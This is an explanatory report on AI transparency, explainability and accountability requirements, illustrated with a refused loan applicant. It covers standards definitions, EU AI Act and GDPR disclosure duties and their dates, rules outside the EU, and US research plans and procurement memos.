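# Explainability and transparency requirements for AI systems: what they ask for, and how to meet and test them

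## What transparency, explainability and accountability mean, and who needs them

Laws, technical standards and professional codes require artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations that run them to be transparent, explainable and accountable. A system is transparent when the people who have a stake in it receive appropriate information about it. It is explainable when a given audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour. Accountability belongs to people and organisations, not to software. An identified person or body must answer for what the system does, and others can make them put it right.

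The terms "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability" spread through policy documents as lenders, employers and hospitals adopted machine learning, in which software fits a model to past data instead of following decision rules written by hand. Such a model can have millions of numerical parameters, too many for even its developers to follow. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. The paper adds that the guidelines' definitions of transparency are vague and differ from one another.

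### One refused loan, five audiences

For example, a lender uses a model trained on its past loans to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to fall behind on repayments. The model bases its estimate on the applicant's income, existing debts, missed payments and years of credit history. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above a fixed limit, and it has just refused one applicant.

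A lender is being transparent when it tells an applicant that a model scored her application and gives its regulator an account of the training data and error rates. She still wouldn't know why her own score was low. Explainability would let her find out, for example, that two missed payments outweighed a decent income. Even with that explanation, she may have nobody to complain to, which is a failure of accountability.

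Accountability requires more than naming who is responsible. The trustworthiness vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2022) ties it to an allocated responsibility, which can come from regulation, agreement or delegation. The entry for *accountability* in the catalogue of ISS, Serbia's standards institute, adds a duty to inform and explain, and consequences that the interested parties can enforce. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, applies the duty to everyone who develops, deploys or operates a system, according to their role. They should also keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries. If our lender bought its model from a vendor, both firms would be accountable, but for different things.

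A loan applicant wants reasons that she can understand and, if possible, act on. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, uses such an applicant as an example and recommends explanations that pick out the inputs under her control. It accepts that these explanations may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Giving her the developer's view would not help. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, warns that aggregate weights are not immediately understandable to end users and do not always match the original model, and so can leave a legal right to explanation without effect.

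The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score or override it. Analysts who review payment-fraud alerts face a similar decision. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud model that screens about 4.2 million transactions a day with a precision of 0.71, which means that roughly 29 of every 100 transactions it flags are legitimate. To identify these, analysts need to see which features drove each flag. The system has 200 milliseconds to prepare the data, compute the score and produce the explanation.

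Regulators care about the whole population of applicants. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from an association of investment professionals, lists traceable documentation, accountability logs and fairness metrics among the things regulators require. Regulators also need to examine individual cases. In the fraud system, they and compliance officers want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment.

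The auditor checks whether the lender did what its documents claim, and needs the documents, the logs and something to compare them with. According to the CFA Institute, internal auditors benchmark automated systems against traditional human reasoning. Winfield and colleagues describe increasing levels of evidence for outside certifiers. The lowest level is paperwork showing how the maker tested the system, and higher levels include the source code and whatever else a certifier needs to repeat the tests.

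The developer is looking for faults, such as a model that treats a blank income field as an income of zero. A feature-by-feature breakdown of several thousand refusals might expose that error, but the letter to the applicant probably wouldn't, because it would just give "insufficient income" as the reason.

These are roles, and one person can take on several of them. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people adopted the viewpoints of roles other than their own. A loan officer who handles a complaint, for example, briefly becomes something like an auditor. The audiences may also have opposing interests. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with legal experts on explanations under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses a loan scenario much like this one. It assumes that the bank explains truthfully and voluntarily,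 but acknowledges that the interests of bank and customer may differ. Outside a study, nobody can take truthful, voluntary explanations for granted, so someone other than the lender, in practice an auditor or a regulator, must be able to check the applicant's letter against the record of what the model did.

### Two definitions of explainability, and what follows from the choice

ISO/IEC define explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The audience can be anyone, expert or not. Transparency means that the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system, such as its limitations, design choices and data sources. TS 6254 states that its concept of explainability does not include transparency.

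The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines the terms differently in IEEE 7001-2021, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, transparency is the transfer of information to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

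| What the lender provides | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | IEEE 7001 (draft wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasons for the refusal, for the applicant | Explainability | Explainability, and therefore transparency |
| Technical breakdown of the same refusal, for an auditor | Explainability, for another audience | Transparency only |
| Summary of data sources and design choices, for the regulator | Transparency | Transparency, if it bears on the causes of decisions |
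| Reasons that would support a refusal but that the model did not use | Can count as an explanation | Neither |

Suppose a contract includes the requirement "the scoring system shall be explainable". Under the IEEE definition, this protects the applicant and other lay people. The lender could meet it without giving the auditor anything, because the auditor's needs fall under transparency. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the requirement is incomplete until somebody names the audience.

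The last row of the table matters more. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an explanation can express either a rationale (causes that did affect the decision) or a justification (information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the model used it). A lender could therefore give the applicant a sound argument for refusing her that played no part in her score. The IEEE wording excludes this by requiring explanations to be honest and relevant to causes. Anyone who builds on TS 6254 has to add a requirement for fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. The specification's term for one part of fidelity is "behavioural accuracy", which is whether the outcomes an explanation leads to agree with the system's actual decisions. On balance, the ISO/IEC definition seems the better base for a written requirement because the author has to name an audience, but only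 if IEEE's honesty condition is added.

The two standards also divide audiences differently. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the published IEEE standard's audiences as users, certifiers, investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the broader public. A refused applicant fits none of these neatly, because the loan officer is the user and the applicant is more than a member of the public. ISO/IEC list the "AI subject" as a separate stakeholder.

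Other bodies define these words differently. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, finds no clear consensus in the research literature or among standards initiatives. He reports that the US standards institute NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, explicitly uses the two words the opposite way round. It also shows that financial regulators disagree about the audience. One US bank regulator refers to what bank personnel can reasonably understand, while Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority refers to what can be put in non-technical terms. In the taxonomy that *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) attributes to the researcher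 Zachary Lipton, transparency is a part of explainability, the reverse of the IEEE arrangement. It is therefore safer for a requirement to define the term it uses than to rely on the word alone.

### Local and global explanations, readable models and post hoc methods

A local explanation accounts for one output, for example "your application failed mainly because of two missed payments in the past year". A global explanation describes how the model generally determines its outputs, for example "across all applicants, missed payments and existing debt raise the estimated risk most". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. This is roughly right, but the people in Hoffman's interviews needed both, and sometimes wanted global explanations that referred to particular cases. An applicant who suspects discrimination,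 for instance, can't tell much from an explanation of her own case alone.

An explanation can come from the model itself if people can read the model directly. They can do this with a short decision tree, which might contain a rule such as "if the applicant has missed more than one payment and debts exceed half of income, refuse". Schnurr gives logistic regression as another example, since it assigns each input a weight that anyone with some training can inspect. Readability depends on size as well as type. ISO/IEC point out that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, even if people can inspect it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once. By that measure, a tree with two hundred branches is as unreadable to most people as a neural network.

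When nobody can read a model, developers use post hoc explanations, which they build by analysing the model after training. One common type, feature attribution, shows how much each input contributed to an output, for example "missed payments contributed 40% of your risk score, debt 30%". Another, the counterfactual explanation, states which changes to the inputs would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give this example for a lay customer: "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

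A readable model is its own explanation, so there is little risk that the explanation misrepresents the model, but Schnurr observes that simplifying a model to make it readable typically reduces its accuracy somewhat. Post hoc methods keep the accurate model and add a separate explanation, which can be wrong about how the model works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list known weaknesses of these methods, including explanations that misrepresent the model's decision and explanations that change drastically after a small change in the input. There is also no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

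### Systems that change after release

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, describe adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that lets a system's behaviour change while in use, so the same inputs may later produce different results. The Act treats adaptiveness as optional, so a system that never learns after release can still legally be an AI system. ISO/IEC's general AI vocabulary (2022) uses the related term "continuous learning" for incremental training during operation.

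This definition of "adaptive" is too narrow for someone writing requirements. A lender may freeze its model and have staff retrain it every few months, or replace a component such as the credit bureau feed. Applicants then face a different system, even though nothing in it "self-learns". It is more useful to call a system adaptive whenever its behaviour changes after release, whether through continued learning, retraining or replaced parts.

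Suppose the lender tells the applicant in March that it would have approved her with 15% less debt. She pays the debt down and applies again in September. By then the lender has retrained the model, which now gives more weight to the length of her credit history, and the lender refuses her again. The March explanation was accurate, but only for the earlier model. A requirement written before release, such as "explanations shall match the model", therefore has to specify which version it means and how long the lender must stand by what it told people. It also has to define what counts as a change to the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that some supervisors' rules on managing model risk prescribe steps for model changes, but that it is unclear what constitutes a change in an AI model.

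### What force a document has

Only some of the documents that use these terms are legally binding. The AI Act and the GDPR create duties that authorities and courts can enforce against a lender. Official guidance on a law has less force than the law, even when the same institutions were involved in both. The European Commission states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

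A government plan sets out what a government intends to do, for example to fund research, instruct its agencies or propose legislation. It may show a lender what is coming, but it creates no duty for the lender until an agency or a legislature acts on it. A research programme pays people to develop methods, which a lender is free to use or ignore. For example, the US defence research agency DARPA issued a call for work on explainable AI in 2016.

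Voluntary standards cause the most confusion because many are worded as obligations. IEEE 7001 sets requirements that a system must meet to be labelled compliant, but no firm has to seek the label. A standard gains legal effect when a contract or a law refers to it. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows certain European standards is presumed to comply with the legal requirements those standards cover. Standards also matter because the law leaves much open. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis of the AI Act which concluded that the Act's provisions are too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. A lender can therefore be legally required to explain a decision but have to rely on a voluntary standard to measure whether it has done so.

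## What the law requires to be disclosed and explained

In the EU, a lender that scores loan applicants with a model has duties under both the AI Act and the GDPR. The GDPR has a general principle of transparency, but the duties a lender can check its compliance against are narrower. Each one applies to a particular party and kind of use, and is owed to a particular recipient. Knowing these three facts is usually enough to find the right article.

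### Who acts, for what use, and towards whom

The AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current definitions. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If our lender buys its scoring model, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender builds the model itself, it is both, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act also covers a firm outside the EU when someone uses its system's output inside the EU.

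A lender can become the provider of a model it bought, for example by modifying it substantially or using it for a new, high-risk purpose. The original vendor must then cooperate with the lender and share the information it needs. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender that wants to adapt a general analytics tool for credit scoring should therefore read the vendor's terms first.

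The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system's use determines whether it is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include evaluating people's creditworthiness and certain uses in hiring, education and policing. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

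The credit scoring entry in Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the duties that apply to our lender's model don't apply to the payment-fraud model in the previous section. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, as credit scoring does.

The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's documentation and transparency articles do not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law. For other products, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well. Manufacturers therefore have to read their sector's law alongside the Act.

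### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July. According to its preamble, the change was made because the technical standards that firms need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them.

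The amendment postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them and the obligations of their providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Article 50, which covers chatbots and synthetic content, is in Chapter IV and still applies from 2 August 2026.

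Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the release of the first unit counts, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy of a scoring model before that date can keep selling the model without the new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could release a model in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if it never significantly redesigned the model. But few credit models stay unchanged for long, so most lenders probably shouldn't rely on this.

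### What authorities receive

Article 11, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess whether products comply) enough information to judge compliance for themselves. The article does not entitle a loan applicant to see it.

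Annex IV of the Act, on the European Commission's site, lists the contents. Several items concern explanation directly. The provider must describe:

- how the system and its algorithms work in general, which objective they optimise, and how much each parameter matters
- the main design choices, and the reasoning and assumptions behind them
- any trade-offs made in order to comply with the Act's requirements
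- the technical measures that deployers need in order to interpret the outputs.

For the lender's model, this means stating, for example, that the developers trained it to predict missed payments within two years, and explaining why they chose that period. It also means reporting accuracy for specific groups of people and including test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, and the amendment extended this option to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

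Together, these items give a global explanation of the model. Neither the annex nor Article 12, which covers logs, requires an explanation of any individual decision. Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and let deployers monitor its operation. A log of the time, model version and score might serve all these purposes without showing why an applicant got her score. A lender that wants to reconstruct the reasons for a refusal has to ask for more than Article 12 requires.

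The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Article 26 in the European Commission's text. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep these logs as part of the records that law already requires. Six months may be too short if a borrower complains a year later, so the lender needs to check the other laws that apply to it before deleting anything.

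A deployer that scores creditworthiness must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and notify the national authority of the results. The amendment lets it reuse the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. Also under the amendment, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request documentation from the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices the Act. That authority must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating the lender could therefore read documentation that the applicant cannot see.

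### What the provider must tell the deployer

The lender's staff depend on what the vendor tells them. Article 13, in the European Commission's text, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The system must come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that state its intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks.

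Three items in the instructions concern explanation. The vendor must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". The vendor must also include, again where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output, and must describe the human oversight measures, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret.

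The wording requires systems to be designed so that deployers can interpret their outputs, but it requires a description of a system's ability to explain those outputs only if the system has that ability. A vendor could argue that it complies by documenting what a credit score of 640 means, how often people with that score miss payments, and when the score is unreliable. A loan officer could use the score sensibly with this information and still be unable to say why a particular applicant received it.

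Article 13 also supports the vendor's argument because it ties the required degree of transparency to the provider's and deployer's obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, while the applicant's right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. So the lender may owe the applicant an explanation that the vendor had no clear duty to make possible. The lender can close this gap with a purchase contract that requires reasons for each individual score.

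### What people learn when they meet an AI system or its content

Article 50, in the European Commission's text, covers situations in which people might not realise that AI is involved. It applies whether or not the system is high-risk, and has four main duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person.
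- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect its origin.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

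People must receive this information clearly, by the time they first interact with the system or encounter the content. There are exceptions for law enforcement and for standard editing tools, and lighter rules for artistic work.

Under Article 50, if the lender's website has a chatbot that helps people fill in their applications, the chatbot's provider must make sure they know it is a chatbot. The scoring model runs in the background and never converses with the applicant, so the article does not require anyone to tell her about it. The article also does not require anyone to give reasons for either system's output.

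The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, confirm that these obligations apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The extension covers only marking, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

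### What people affected by a decision can ask for

Article 26(11) is one of two articles of the Act that protect the loan applicant herself. It requires deployers of systems listed in Annex III to inform people when such a system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. The lender must do this without being asked, but only has to disclose that the system is in use. A recital, in the wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the notice should include the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions it makes, and the person's right to an explanation. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble that guide interpretation but do not create duties. Under Article 26(7), employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

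Article 86, in the European Commission's text, is the right to an explanation. It applies under these conditions:

1. The deployer took a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded, and so are systems that are high-risk only because of the product they belong to.
2. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her to a similarly significant degree.
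3. She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. No other EU law already gives her this right, and no exception in EU or national law applies.

She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". For example, the lender would have to tell her that the model's score led to an automatic refusal and that missed payments were the main element. The article does not mention the model's parameters, the changes that would have led to approval, or a deadline for the reply.

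It is also unclear how much the output must have influenced the decision. Article 86 refers to a decision taken "on the basis of" the output, while the preamble, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, has "based mainly upon". If a loan officer weighs the score equally with an interview, the applicant has a good case under the article but a weaker one under the recital. Under the recital, the explanation should also give people a basis on which to exercise their rights. This is a useful test of quality, and an explanation too vague to support a complaint would fail it.

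Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned two manuals on such requests from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025), one for businesses that have to answer them and one for consumers who want to make them.

### When Article 86 starts to apply

The Act does not state a date for Article 86, so the date has to be inferred from Article 113, which makes the Act applicable from 2 August 2026 except for the provisions it lists. The amendment set later dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On this reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

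The change in wording supports this. The original text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, delayed the rules on products together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever they appeared in the Act. The amended version drops that phrase and names three sections. Article 26(11), by contrast, is in Section 3 and clearly does not apply until 2 December 2027.

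A lender can argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its model. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the Annex III uses high-risk, Article 6(2), is in a postponed section. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

The other objection is harder to answer. Article 111(2), the rule on older systems, exempts their operators from all of "this Regulation" except its prohibitions, not just from Chapter III. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers. Every scoring model in use today came out before 2 December 2027. If that is the relevant date, no private lender yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86, even though the article formally applies. The date is slightly uncertain because Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", and parts of that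 chapter apply from different dates. However, the preamble refers to the date of the "relevant provisions", which for credit scoring is most naturally December 2027.

The most defensible conclusion is that Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but that an applicant cannot count on enforcing it before 2 December 2027. Even then, the applicant could rely on it only if the lender's system is new or significantly redesigned, or falls under the special rule for public authorities. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A lender would still be unwise to wait, because the GDPR already gives many applicants a similar right.

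### What the GDPR adds

The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on personal data in place, so a lender has to comply with both. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and puts its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. For a loan application, the controller is normally the lender, even if another company built the model.

Three articles of the GDPR require the same disclosure at different times. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from the applicant, Article 14 when it gets data from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 when the applicant asks for access to her data. In each case, at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers, the lender must tell her that it uses automated decision-making and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences for her.

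The lender must give the Article 13 notice when it collects the data, before it has made a decision, so the notice can only describe how the scoring works in general. An Article 15 request, however, can come after the refusal, and the lender normally has one month to answer it. The meaning of "the logic involved" in such a reply was disputed for years, until the Court of Justice addressed it in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

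Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but the article itself does not.

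A lender that refuses everyone above a fixed risk limit is making solely automated decisions. If a loan officer genuinely reconsiders each case, Article 22 of the GDPR normally does not apply, and Article 86 of the AI Act will add most in these cases. A lender cannot always avoid Article 22 by having another company calculate the score. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

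The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act amendment. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lawmakers separated the AI Act amendment and passed it first. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported after that amendment took effect that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation, so the existing wording of Articles 13 to 15 and 22 remained in force in the summer of 2026.

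### Four regimes outside the EU

Other countries have divided these duties differently. The four sets of rules described here are given as they stood at the end of 2025.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, protects people who are refused credit, whether a model or a human made the decision. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, which is close to the honesty condition in the IEEE standard. The explanation can still give very little detail, since a lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why this counted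 against her.

California's privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on lending, housing and jobs. Businesses must give notice before using it, offer an opt-out with some exceptions, and, when a consumer asks, explain the logic and that consumer's outcome. The underlying privacy statute exempts personal information that is subject to federal financial privacy law, which includes much of the data in a consumer loan application. The regulations may therefore affect our lender more when it hires staff than when it grants loans.

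Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private lenders. A department must first assess a system's impact and assign the system one of four impact levels. It must tell people in advance that automation will play a part in the decision, and then explain the result, with more detail about the individual case at higher levels. The directive sets out in unusual detail what a meaningful explanation contains, including the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the principal factors behind the decision. Anyone drafting an explanation under Article 86 could use this list.

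The United Kingdom requires central government departments, and some other public bodies that deal with the public, to publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record describes what a tool does, why the body uses it, what data it relies on, and how humans oversee it. The records are written for the general public and don't give individuals the reasons for a decision. The requirement is government policy, not a statute. It doesn't cover private lenders in Britain, but they have to follow data protection law, whose rules on automated decisions Parliament rewrote in 2025.

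### The duties by holder and recipient

The dates for the high-risk duties are subject to the exemption for older systems.

| Duty | Holder | Recipient | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11: technical documentation | Provider | Authorities, notified bodies | General logic, design choices, testing, accuracy, changes | 2 Dec 2027 (listed uses); 2 Aug 2028 (products) |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26(6): logs | Provider builds the capability; deployer keeps the logs | Deployer and, for supervision, authorities | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring; kept at least six months | As for Article 11 |
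| AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, help with interpreting outputs | As for Article 11 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1): AI interaction | Provider | People using the system | The fact that they are dealing with AI | 2 Aug 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2): marking | Provider | Anyone checking the content | Machine-readable mark | 2 Aug 2026; 2 Dec 2026 for systems already on the market |
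| AI Act, Article 50(3) and (4): disclosure | Deployer | People exposed to the system or content | Use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation; artificial origin of deepfakes and some public-interest text | 2 Aug 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26(7): workplace notice | Employer as deployer | Workers and their representatives | The fact that a high-risk system will be used | As for Article 11 |
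| AI Act, Article 26(11): notice of use | Deployer | People subject to decisions | The fact that a listed high-risk system is in use | 2 Dec 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Deployer | Affected person, on request | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Formally 2 Aug 2026; in practice probably 2 Dec 2027 |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14: notice | Controller | Person whose data it processes | Existence of automated decisions, logic involved, consequences | Since May 2018 |
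| GDPR, Article 15: access | Controller | The same person, on request | The same information | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22: safeguards | Controller | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Human intervention, chance to respond and contest | Since May 2018 |
| US, Regulation B | Creditor | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to them | In force |
| California regulations | Business | Consumer | Notice before use, opt-out, logic and outcome on request | 1 Jan 2027 |
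| Canada's directive | Federal department | Person subject to the decision | Advance notice and an explanation scaled to impact | In force |
| UK recording standard | Central government and some other public bodies | The public | Published record of the tool | In force |

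## What government plans and research programmes ask for

A law can require a lender to explain why it refused a loan, but it doesn't supply a method. Governments can pay researchers to find one, through plans and programmes. They can also refuse to buy from vendors that won't disclose certain things. Such a condition binds only firms that want the contract, but those firms have to meet it like any other contract term. It can also go further than a law would, since nobody is obliged to sell to the government.

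### The US research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

In 2016 the United States published its first plan for federal AI research, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The plan called increasing "explainability" or "transparency" a key research challenge and used the two words interchangeably. Deep learning was opaque to users, while decision trees came with built-in explanations but were generally less accurate. The plan therefore asked researchers for systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results to users", which, read strictly, excludes most post hoc methods.

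The 2016 plan treated accountability, like fairness and transparency, as something to design into a system. Under the plan, people should be able to interpret a system's decisions easily so that they can examine them for bias. The passage doesn't identify anyone who would have to answer for a biased decision, although the standards bodies' definitions of accountability centre on having someone answerable.

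The update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), repeated that passage almost word for word. It added a warning that growing complexity may make decisions harder to explain in ways that justify a high level of trust. It also listed work that federal agencies had started since 2016, including the Explainable AI programme at the defence agency DARPA and a joint fund for fairness research from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon.

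The request had changed by the time of the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), which calls explainability a difficult technical problem. The plan uses "interpretability" in another sense, to mean whether users can make sense of a system's behaviour in context. Besides solving the technical problem, somebody has to find out who needs the explanation and how best to communicate it. The plan cites research showing that people overestimate how well others understand them. A developer's opinion that a refusal letter is clear is therefore poor evidence that the applicant will understand it.

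The 2023 plan is also much more concrete about accountability. It asks for:

- metrics and frameworks for accountability
- "recorders", so that investigators can replicate failures and work out what went wrong
- standards for traceability
- auditing methods that scale, and enough trained people to carry them out
- AI standards written into agencies' requests for proposals.

It also warns that a "human in the loop" does not reliably catch errors, even though it may make a system look fairer. This matters to a lender that relies on its loan officers to correct the model. None of the three plans sets a minimum level of explainability, but the 2023 plan asks for the metrics needed to set one.

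China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017, had a research goal too, machine learning with high explainability and a strong ability to generalise. But it also announced regulation, calling for an open and transparent system of supervision that would hold designers accountable and cover everything from the design of algorithms to their use. A first set of AI laws and ethical norms was to be in place by 2025. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. This doesn't show that the plan caused the law, but a Chinese lender could reasonably have read the plan as advance notice, whereas a lender could learn from the American plans mainly which tools might become available.

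### What Washington asks for now

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, includes interpretability among its research priorities, but for a different reason from the 2016 plan, which used the example of a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. According to the Action Plan, as quoted by the trade publication Breaking Defense, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, as in defence. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan as setting nonbinding policy goals. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to government.

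The binding demands come through purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It implements a presidential order that federal agencies buy only truthful, politically neutral LLMs. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures so that LLM contracts require compliance with these principles and staff can report outputs that violate them.

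To judge compliance, agencies must ask vendors for information. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* says the minimum includes an acceptable use policy and "model, system, and/or data cards", which are short documents that summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. Vendors must also supply resources for end users and, as the news site ExecutiveGov reports, a way for users to give feedback. An agency that wants more can ask about training stages, evaluations, the controls available to the organisation, and third-party modifications. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numerical parameters that vendors guard most closely.

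According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, the memo allows for resellers by varying the amount of information agencies request with how close the vendor is to the LLM's original developer. Agencies must also ask about LLMs built into other products. The memo leaves it to the buyer to ask for information, whereas the EU's AI Act requires the provider to inform the deployer.

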